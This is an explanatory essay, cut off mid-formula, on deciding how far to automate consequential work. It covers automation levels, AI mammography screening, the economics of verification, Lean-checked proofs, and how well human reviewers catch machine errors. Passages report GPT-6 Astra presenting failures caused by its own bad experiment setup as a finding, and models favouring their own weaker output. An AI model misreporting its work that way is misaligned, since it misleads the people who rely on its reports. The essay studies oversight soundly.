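# How far to automate consequential work: verifiability, reversibility, insurability and retained human understanding

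## Deciding step by step how much to automate

The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) defines automation roughly as the use of a device or system to do all or part of something that a person used to do or could do. This definition covers autopilots, spell checkers and programs that set insurance premiums. Researchers have argued about how much to automate since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do well and what machines do well. The argument matters most for consequential workflows, which are sequences of steps whose errors can seriously harm people, property or rights. Examples include paying pensions, dosing patients and reading medical scans.

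An organization can choose the degree of automation (how much the machine does, from offering information to acting without asking) separately for each step of a job. To pay a pension claim, for example, an office collects documents, checks them against the rules, decides on an amount and sends the money. It could let software collect the documents unsupervised and still leave the decision about the amount to a caseworker.

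Hornbæk and colleagues point out two problems with the simplest policy, which is to automate everything a machine can do. First, the human job then consists of whatever designers found too hard or too expensive to automate. Second, the people doing that job become more important as automation approaches its maximum, because an automated error may continue until one of them steps in. Another policy is to give each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, but they consider this hard to carry out in real projects. Dividing the work for the greatest economic efficiency requires an accurate model of costs and performance, which designers rarely have.

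### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard tool for thinking about single steps. It splits work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A system that swings a radar sensor towards a target automates the acquisition of information. One that predicts the output of an industrial plant from past readings automates analysis, and one that picks a route around bad weather automates the choice of action.

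The line between analysis and choice is easy to miss. A program that estimates a woman's chance of having cancer at 3% has analysed her scan. If it also treats 3% as too low to call her back, its cutoff reflects a judgement about the harm of a missed tumour relative to that of a false alarm. Hornbæk and colleagues make this point more generally, arguing that automating a decision builds in assumptions about costs and values, whether or not anyone states them.

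Each stage can be automated to any degree, from not at all to completely. The usual measure is a ten-level scale. Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank first devised it for the remote control of undersea vehicles, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house AI systems by risk. The examples in the right-hand column below are for an imaginary office that pays suppliers' invoices.

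| Level | What the machine does | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision | A clerk reads the invoice and decides |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen lists pay, part-pay, query and reject |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen offers pay or query |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends payment |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | The clerk clicks a button and the program pays |
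| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The program pays at 5 p.m. unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The program pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The program pays; the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The program pays and reports only unusual payments |
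| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The program pays; the clerk hears nothing and has no say |

The steps on this scale are not equal in size. Up to level 4 the person still has to act. At level 5 the system acts only with the person's approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects, even if the person is away. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all.

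The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has turned the scale into design guidance. In the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 design standard, it recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It allows high levels where uncertainty and risk are low. Parasuraman and colleagues offer a fuller procedure for choosing a level. They first consider the effects on human performance, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

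### One scan, several levels

Breast screening shows how much the stages of a process can differ. In Germany's programme, a radiographer takes four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through this programme at 12 sites where radiologists could use AI software from the Berlin company Vara. Radiographers still gathered the information. Analysis was almost fully automatic, with the software assessing every examination and tagging 56.7% as normal. Radiologists kept the decision and still read the images tagged as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal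 but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the group read with AI, they also sent 8,032 scans to a conference despite the software's normal tag, and found 20 cancers among them. On the ten-level scale, the analysis was near the top and the decision was no higher than level 4.

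Vara has since moved the decision up the scale in two steps. In October 2025 it received a European certificate for software that reads mammograms independently in place of the second radiologist. In September 2026 it received European certification for a mode in which the software reports clearly normal scans without a radiologist looking at them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining scans. Vara notes that software for diabetic eye disease had reached this point many years earlier. One screening programme can now run the decision at level 7 or above for some women and at level 4 or below for others, depending on what the analysis finds.

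The evidence for this last move is thinner than the evidence for the assisted mode. Constantin observes that the company's headline study tested a different arrangement, with radiologists still reading. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, calculated that if the software had closed every normal-tagged case by itself, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group read without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. This makes the autonomous mode plausible, but the calculation used past cases from a study in which radiologists chose when to use the software and nobody worked in that mode. The FAA's rule does not settle the matter either, because a clearly normal scan carries little uncertainty but a wrong answer would be just as harmful.

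### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can refer to at least three arrangements. A person may approve each action before it takes effect, as the radiologists in the German study did. A person may instead supervise the system as it runs, with the power to stop it, or afterwards review records of what it did. Only approval is a human check in the strict sense, which means a review before the output takes effect.

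Approval gives the most control over individual cases but takes the most time. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, so the tag saved some effort but not all of it. Approval also depends on the approver actually looking, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which is known as automation bias.

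Under supervision, people monitor the system as a whole instead of checking each case, as with Vara's autonomous mode for breast screening. *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, in AuntMinnieEurope, describes a monitoring system that sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in the X-ray hardware and in daily performance. According to MedTech Dive, the company says this helped it meet the European Union's requirement of continuous human oversight for high-risk AI. Such monitoring can reveal that a clinic's results have drifted since it changed its X-ray machine, but it is much less likely to reveal that the software missed a tumour in one woman, which a second radiologist might have seen.

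Review afterwards takes the least effort of these arrangements, because the reviewer can check a sample without time pressure. It can correct future decisions, but it helps people already harmed only if someone can still undo the damage.

### What makes work consequential

The first step is to assess how severe an error would be. A misfiled e-mail wastes a minute of someone's time, while a missed cancer may kill a patient. Severity depends on the context as well as the action, since deleting a file is trivial if it is a draft but grave if it is the only copy of a court record.

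A mild error can become serious when it affects many people. If a radiologist sets her threshold slightly too high, the error affects her own patients, but the same error in software affects every woman at every site that uses it, from the day it is installed.

Designers forget consent more easily than any other consideration. An investor who lets a program trade with his own savings has accepted the risk and can withdraw, whereas a benefits claimant has usually accepted nothing and cannot apply elsewhere. Screening falls somewhere in between. Women choose to attend, but in the German study the radiologists decided scan by scan whether to consult the AI, and when the radiographer took the images, neither she nor the woman knew what they would choose. Consent affects who may fairly be asked to bear the risk, and so how much caution an organisation owes before it automates a step, though it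 does not make an injury smaller.

No formula combines the three. A fraud filter that blocks a million bank cards for an hour and a dosing program that poisons one patient are both consequential, but they need different precautions.

### What AI agents change

The four-stage model assumes that a designer can list the steps in advance, which holds less well for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it makes a plan, browses, writes and runs code, fills in forms, and revises the plan when it meets an obstacle. Because the agent chooses many of the steps itself, nobody can assign each one a level of automation beforehand.

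Feng and colleagues respond by classifying the user's role. The user may be an operator who directs everything, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential, or an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency stop. ARC adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance as the user's involvement decreases. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such classifications, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

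The Feng paper's most useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They can also limit what an agent can do by withholding tools. An agent with access only to a calculator can do little damage, even if it runs all night without supervision.

Small errors compound over long sequences of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, and many mistakes are harmless, so this figure is an illustration of compounding, not a prediction for any particular product. Feng and colleagues also mention, however, that human intervention may add errors the agent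 would have avoided when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

One practical way to decide is to set a level of automation for each kind of action, wherever it occurs in the sequence. A company might let an agent read and draft freely but require approval for any payment or deletion. The weakness is that the agent may not recognize which of its actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list how it can do so reliably as an open question. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, in which case an approval step may involve no person.

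### Why average accuracy is not enough

A machine can make fewer mistakes than a person and still be useless, so error counts alone can't decide whether to automate a step. Of the 461,818 women in the German screening study, 2,881 had a cancer that the screening found, or 6.2 in every 1,000. A program that called every mammogram normal would have been right about roughly 99.4% of these women and would have found no cancer. The radiologists recalled 19,330 women, 16,449 of whom did not have cancer. If each of those recalls counts as an error, the radiologists were wrong about 3.6% of the women, nearly six times as often as the program.

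Two programs with the same error rate can also differ in how useful they are. Each might misjudge 100 of 10,000 scans, an error rate of 1%, in a group with about 62 cancers. One raises 95 false alarms and misses 5 cancers, while the other raises 50 false alarms and misses 50 cancers. False alarms do real harm, since they bring anxiety, more imaging and sometimes a needless biopsy, but few people would call the two programs equally good.

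A machine's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor guide to how people will perform with it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

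So the decision has to depend on both how often the machine is wrong and what happens when it is. Four criteria cover different parts of this question. Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can show a result to be right or wrong. Reversibility is how fully, and at what cost, someone can undo the effects of an action. Insurability is whether an insurer can estimate, pool and price the losses a task may cause, which becomes difficult when one faulty model fails for every customer on the same day. Retained understanding is whether people still know the work well enough to judge it, correct it and take it over. Accountability is a separate requirement that a named person or body give reasons for a decision and answer for it. A step can meet all four criteria and still leave the person it harmed with nobody who has to explain the decision.

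## Verifiability: whether a result can be checked, and at what cost

Verifiability covers four questions that people often confuse. Can a result be right or wrong at all? What does a check cost compared with doing the work? How long does it take to find out whether the result was right? And does the check measure what people wanted, or only a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it? A single task can be easy to verify in some of these respects and hard in others.

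| Task | Is there a fact of the matter? | Cost of a check compared with the work | Time until the truth shows | What a check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a column of figures | Yes | About the same | Seconds | Whether these were the right figures to add |
| Writing a computer program | Yes, once someone has written down what it should do | Low for running tests, high for reading the code | Seconds for a crash, years for a rare fault | Inputs that nobody tried and needs that nobody wrote down |
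| Diagnosing cancer from a scan | Usually | Higher, because a biopsy costs more than a reading | Weeks if doctors investigate, years if they don't | Whether the tumour would ever have harmed the patient |
| Hiring one of 50 applicants | Only in part | Much higher, because the firm has to employ the person | Months or years; never for the other 49 | Qualities that a manager's rating leaves out |
| Choosing a research plan | Researchers disagree | Close to the cost of the research | Years | Value that reviews and citations don't reflect |

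A sum is the standard example of checkable work, yet checking it takes about as much effort as doing it, since the usual method is to add the figures again. Sums are safe to automate because doing and checking them both take very little effort and the answer is certain. Other tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 can take two dozen trial divisions, while confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes one multiplication.

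Programs are less certain to be correct than they seem. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura (2025) observes in *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty* that a compiler finds some errors within milliseconds, but software teams often rely on manual review or partial testing for the rest. A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of.

In diagnosis, the delay in discovering a mistake depends on its kind. Further tests reveal a false alarm at breast screening within weeks, but a missed cancer is found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. A clinic that counts errors as they surface will therefore learn of its false alarms long before its misses, and could be tempted to make its software less sensitive when it should make it more so. Errors in hiring are even harder to detect, because a firm whose program rejects the best applicant doesn't see how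 that person would have performed. The firm could hire a few rejected applicants at random to find out how they do, but few firms would pay for that.

Omissions are a particular problem for proxies. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, tested AI agents on tax work. One client, Anna, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because the owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Anyone who checked the answer against Anna's question would have passed it. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to know enough tax law to think of the deadline unprompted.

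### When a check pays for itself

Most consequential tasks allow some kind of check, so an organization must decide whether the check is worth its price. Suppose a person handles a claim for $40 and errs in 2% of cases, while a machine handles it for $1 and errs in 5%. A reviewer checks each of the machine's results for $8 and catches a share *c* of its errors (the catch rate). The person then redoes each caught case for $40, again with a 2% error rate. Each error that gets through costs *L*. Assume for now that the reviewer never rejects a correct result.

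The average cost of a case done by the person is:

40 + 0.02*L*

With the machine and the check, it is:

1 + 8 + 40 × 0.05*c* + [0.05(1 − *c*) + 0.02 × 0.05*c*]*L*

The third term is the price of redoing caught cases. The bracket adds the errors that the reviewer misses to the errors that the person makes when redoing a case. The whole expression simplifies to 9 + 2*c* + (0.05 − 0.049*c*)*L*. Setting the two costs equal and solving for *L* gives the point at which they break even:

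*L* = (31 − 2*c*) / (0.03 − 0.049*c*)

At a catch rate of 70%, the machine with its check costs $10.40 a case, before the cost of errors, and lets errors through in 1.57% of cases. It is cheaper than the person and makes fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice whatever an error costs. At a catch rate of 15%, it costs $9.30 a case and lets errors through in 4.265% of cases. This is $30.70 a case cheaper than the person but adds 0.02265 errors per case, so the person is the better choice once an error costs more than 30.70 / 0.02265, or about $1,355.

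| Catch rate | Cost per case before errors | Cases that stay wrong | Person alone is cheaper if an error costs more than | Check is worth its price if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $9.30 | 4.27% | $1,355 | $1,129 |
| 30% | $9.60 | 3.53% | $1,987 | $585 |
| 50% | $10.00 | 2.55% | $5,455 | $367 |
| 70% | $10.40 | 1.57% | No amount | $274 |

The last column compares the machine with and without the check. The unchecked machine beats the person until an error costs $1,300, and the 15% check raises that limit by only $55. The check is worth its $8 only when an error costs between $1,129 and $1,355. Below that range the office would do better to skip the check, and above it to keep the person. Once the catch rate reaches about 61%, the denominator in the formula falls to zero and the checked machine beats the person whatever an error costs.

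False alarms don't reverse this result. If the reviewer also sends back 10% of the correct results, the 70% case costs $14.20 and leaves 1.76% of results wrong, which is still better than the person on both counts. Hard cases matter more, because the machine's mistakes may fall on the same claims that people find hard. If the person gets 20% of the redone cases wrong instead of 2%, then 2.2% of results stay wrong, and the person alone is cheaper once an error costs more than $14,800. An office therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and which ones, before it relies on a calculation like this.

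### Cost curves and four zones

The office's figures are a snapshot, and the price of the machine's work is falling. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on what happens next (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across the board). They describe two cost curves. The cost to automate a task equals its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it drops as computers and data accumulate. The cost to verify the result is

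cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth shows / expert's experience

and it moves much more slowly, because people gain experience over years. An experienced expert can judge a result without waiting for events to settle it. But experience also raises the expert's wage, and if the wage grows faster than the speed, checking gets dearer.

In their formula, Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an error can go unnoticed as part of the cost of checking. A compiler error shows in milliseconds, but a venture capitalist's mistake may take years to show, and the investor remains answerable for it throughout. This modelling choice probably overstates the cost for some slow tasks. A radiologist can do other work during the three years it takes to learn whether a woman develops cancer, and a firm with many investments can carry the risk on each more cheaply than one partner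 can.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result when a check costs less than the firm's safety budget. These two thresholds divide work into four zones. The zone names come from the paper, and the examples are illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Adding up an invoice |
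| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Rejecting job applicants |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking tap |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Mentoring a new teacher |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. This gap can understate the size of the Runaway Risk Zone, which is the set of tasks that machines can do affordably but people cannot verify affordably. Suppose machines can affordably do 60 tasks in 100, people can affordably verify 50, and 35 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks, but the Runaway Risk Zone contains 25, because machines cannot yet affordably do 15 of the verifiable tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and identify the unverified tasks as the real source of danger.

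Firms still have a reason to enter that zone, because they keep the savings while other people bear many of the errors. In the model, harm equals the amount of machine work, times the share nobody has reliably verified, times the share of that unverified work that departs from what people intended. If machines do 1,000 hours of work, 40% of it is unverified, and a tenth of the unverified work is off target, then 40 hours go into output that only looks useful. A firm that caps this harm can double its machine work each time it halves the unverified share, without exceeding the cap. The paper also argues that automating junior work will leave fewer experts to do the checking.

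The theory fits well with the fact that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. But the plotted curves illustrate equations, not measured costs. The core model also omits the catch rate, the share of errors a check finds. It treats a task as safe if a check is affordable, but an $8 check in the office example above could be nearly worthless or decisive, depending on its catch rate.

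### Machines that check machines

The model's central assumption is that human time limits verification. But programs already test other programs, and language models review one another's work for a tiny fraction of an expert's wage. If the cost of checking work falls as fast as the cost of doing it, the gap need not widen.

Catalini and colleagues deal with part of this by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, they reclassify it as execution, so verification covers only the checks that nobody has mechanized. Human time limits those checks almost by definition. Their more interesting claim, that these checks will remain a large and important group, has to be settled task by task.

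Their other reply is that an AI model checking another AI model's work shares its blind spots, because the two learned from similar data, so a firm that relies on such checks gains false confidence. Suppose a machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and a checker catches 70% of them, leaving 150. A second checker that also catches 70%, but whose misses are independent of the first's, cuts the total to 45. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors, 150 remain, even though the firm's records show that the work passed two reviews. Real checkers fall somewhere between these two cases. The paper represents the problem as a penalty, which it assumes is large but does not measure.

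Hong (2026), writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An office that let such a model choose between its own draft and a colleague's would often keep the worse one.

The reply is much weaker against a different kind of checker, such as a compiler or a calculator that tests a language model's sums, because neither was trained on internet text. A check depends on the worker and the checker failing on different cases, and people don't automatically meet that condition. A reviewer who studied the same flawed textbook the model was trained on, or who trusts a fluent explanation, can share the model's errors.

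### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Mathematics shows how far mechanical checking can go. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take someone reading a line every five seconds about 12 working years to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

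They could do so because the proof was in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that de Moura started in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the older routine, in which mathematicians check and recheck their work by hand and a tiny error can invalidate a finished proof. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks and whether a person or an AI wrote it.

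This guarantee is only that the theorem, as typed, follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the typed statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In ordinary language, the statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. In ordinary mathematics zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns a value there and the statement excludes that case. A reader has to notice such a clause and confirm that it is harmless. The reader also has to check the definition of zeta, since a theorem about a wrongly defined function could be fully proved and of no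 interest.

A Lean file can also prove less than it seems to for cruder reasons. Its author can declare an unproved claim to be an axiom, or write the word "sorry", which tells Lean to tolerate a gap. Someone whose earlier attempt did not settle the hypothesis writes in the Lean community's chat archive that a rebuilt version removes these workarounds and supplies a proof, "not just a def". A def is a definition, which can state the hypothesis without proving it, as Mathlib's does. A short command lists every axiom a proof depends on, so this part of the review is quick.

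The kernel could contain a bug, which is a reason to run more than one checker. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein used his own computer checks to confirm the result and a version of the proof that had been shortened to 76,000 lines. The check does not depend on anyone understanding the argument.

This case fits poorly with the idea that human time limits verification, because people now need to check only a short statement and the definitions it relies on, however long the proof grows. In another case, from October 2025, a "vibe-coded" proof, written by an AI to a person's loose instructions, resolved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, according to Lean's own timeline.

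Few consequential tasks have a short, widely agreed formal statement of what counts as a correct result. A bank could formally specify that a program must never pay the same invoice twice, and then prove that it doesn't. But someone must think of that requirement and all the others, and the list for a large program may be long enough to contain mistakes. For some tasks, such as choosing the right applicant for a job, nobody has a formal statement at all.

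### Judging research proposals

AI safety research includes both kinds of work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can delegate a task even to an AI they don't trust if the result is a number that anyone can easily verify, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. People must still decide which numbers are worth raising, and that decision comes up whenever a laboratory chooses between two research proposals.

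In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices. They used Claude to write safety proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix.

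Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would match the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so by this measure, greater general ability had not improved the models' judgement of proposals.

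The result is weaker evidence about which proposals were good. Baig and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth because nothing better is available, and the 77% comes from pairs chosen for being easy to agree on. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A reader on LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models showed some sign of giving too much weight to how directly each one answered it, a proxy for quality.

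Other tests use different proxies for the missing truth. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations, though its authors suspect this measure is flawed. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real proposals for testing whether models can spot an unworkable method before anyone spends money on it. The labels come from reviewers' opinions, with further expert judgements on 327 proposals.

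*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates research proposals without asking for opinions. It gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions people went on to work in than at turning them into concrete approaches. This method gives an answer within a year and at large scale, but it rewards resemblance to what researchers did, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count against the agent that proposed it.

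### Grading office work by hand

Much ordinary professional work falls between proofs and research taste. People broadly agree on what good work looks like, but they have to read the result to judge it. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own office, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. Its staff wrote a rubric for each task and graded the output as they would an employee's. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

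The two leading models in that round each met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier items, and a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. Someone has to find the faults before anyone can use the rest, so how much work the models save depends on how hard the faults are to find.

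One fault was hard to see from the result alone. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who checked only the write-up would have found a clear claim that matched the data. Catching the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up, which takes longer and requires knowing how such experiments go wrong.

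In the November round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions with easily graded answers, so the index did not show a large difference that staff found by reading the work. The scores reflect the standards of one small organization and may not carry over to other offices, but easily graded benchmarks could fail to show similar differences there too.

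Checks that take little effort to run also need to be verified. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks that others use to measure AI, verified one and found three flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for Epoch to judge them.

Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. A colleague can also check a basic chart against the data in a minute or two.

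## What a human check is worth

In the claims office above, a reviewer who caught 70% of the machine's errors was clearly worth paying, while one who caught 15% barely mattered. The office can't tell which kind of reviewer it has just by requiring someone to approve each result. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people monitor machines. Many of their results are discouraging, and laziness explains little of the problem.

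### Why people miss a machine's errors

People can miss a machine's errors in several ways. They may accept its advice too readily (automation bias), or notice fewer faults when a machine is also watching than when they watch alone (complacency). They also get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, even when no machine gives advice (the vigilance decrement).

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both automation bias and complacency. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

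The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). This gap is a measure of complacency. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six, which is a strong form of automation bias.

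These students followed the aid's bad instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about four times in five when the true figure was 94%. Warning reviewers that a machine makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. Adding a second person may not help either, since two-person crews in a follow-up study did no better than individuals at noticing what the aid had missed. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But they were worse at handling the aid's failures, which are the cases a human check is meant to catch.

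The classic test of vigilance came out of the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem. People watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported whenever it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the work of tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour break restored performance completely.

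People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Much of the decline in detection during a watch occurs because people become less willing to report signals, not because their senses dull. After a long run of normal events, they want stronger evidence before they say that something is wrong. This is a reasonable response to experience, but it makes them worse at finding exceptions. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends partly on how often errors occur. If an office replaces a machine that errs in 5% of cases with one that errs in 0.5%, its reviewer will see one error in 200 cases instead of one in 20, and will probably catch a smaller share of them.

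### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic's August post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people handle them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the prompt's text had changed.

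Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human approval look bad. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file did no real harm, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could instead have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. The group that had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

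Figures from ordinary use avoid the artificial setting, but they don't show which commands were dangerous. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, since most commands are harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so 39% isn't a catch rate, but people are clearly willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided individual prompts by either bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

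A separate experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, several of which went beyond what the user had authorized. Participants who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. Bad actions were far more common than in Anthropic's test, and the day was too short for anyone to answer 50 prompts before seeing one. The actions themselves also differed, so the higher catch rate can't be attributed entirely to how common bad actions were.

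At 13.6%, the claims office's $8 check is worth buying only when an error costs between about $1,241 and $1,317. At 5%, it is never worth buying, because it would pay for itself only if an error cost more than about $3,300, and once an error costs more than $1,300 the office should have a person do the work instead.

### The catch rate that delegation needs

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself or hand it to a machine and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. Let *w* be her success rate when working alone, *a* the machine's success rate, *d* the share of tasks she delegates and *c* her catch rate. The chance that a task ends in success is:

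(1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*

These terms cover, in order, the tasks she does herself, the tasks the machine gets right, and the machine's errors that she catches and then corrects. If she delegates everything, *d* is 1 and the first term disappears. Delegation then beats working alone when:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w* > *w*

Solving for the catch rate gives:

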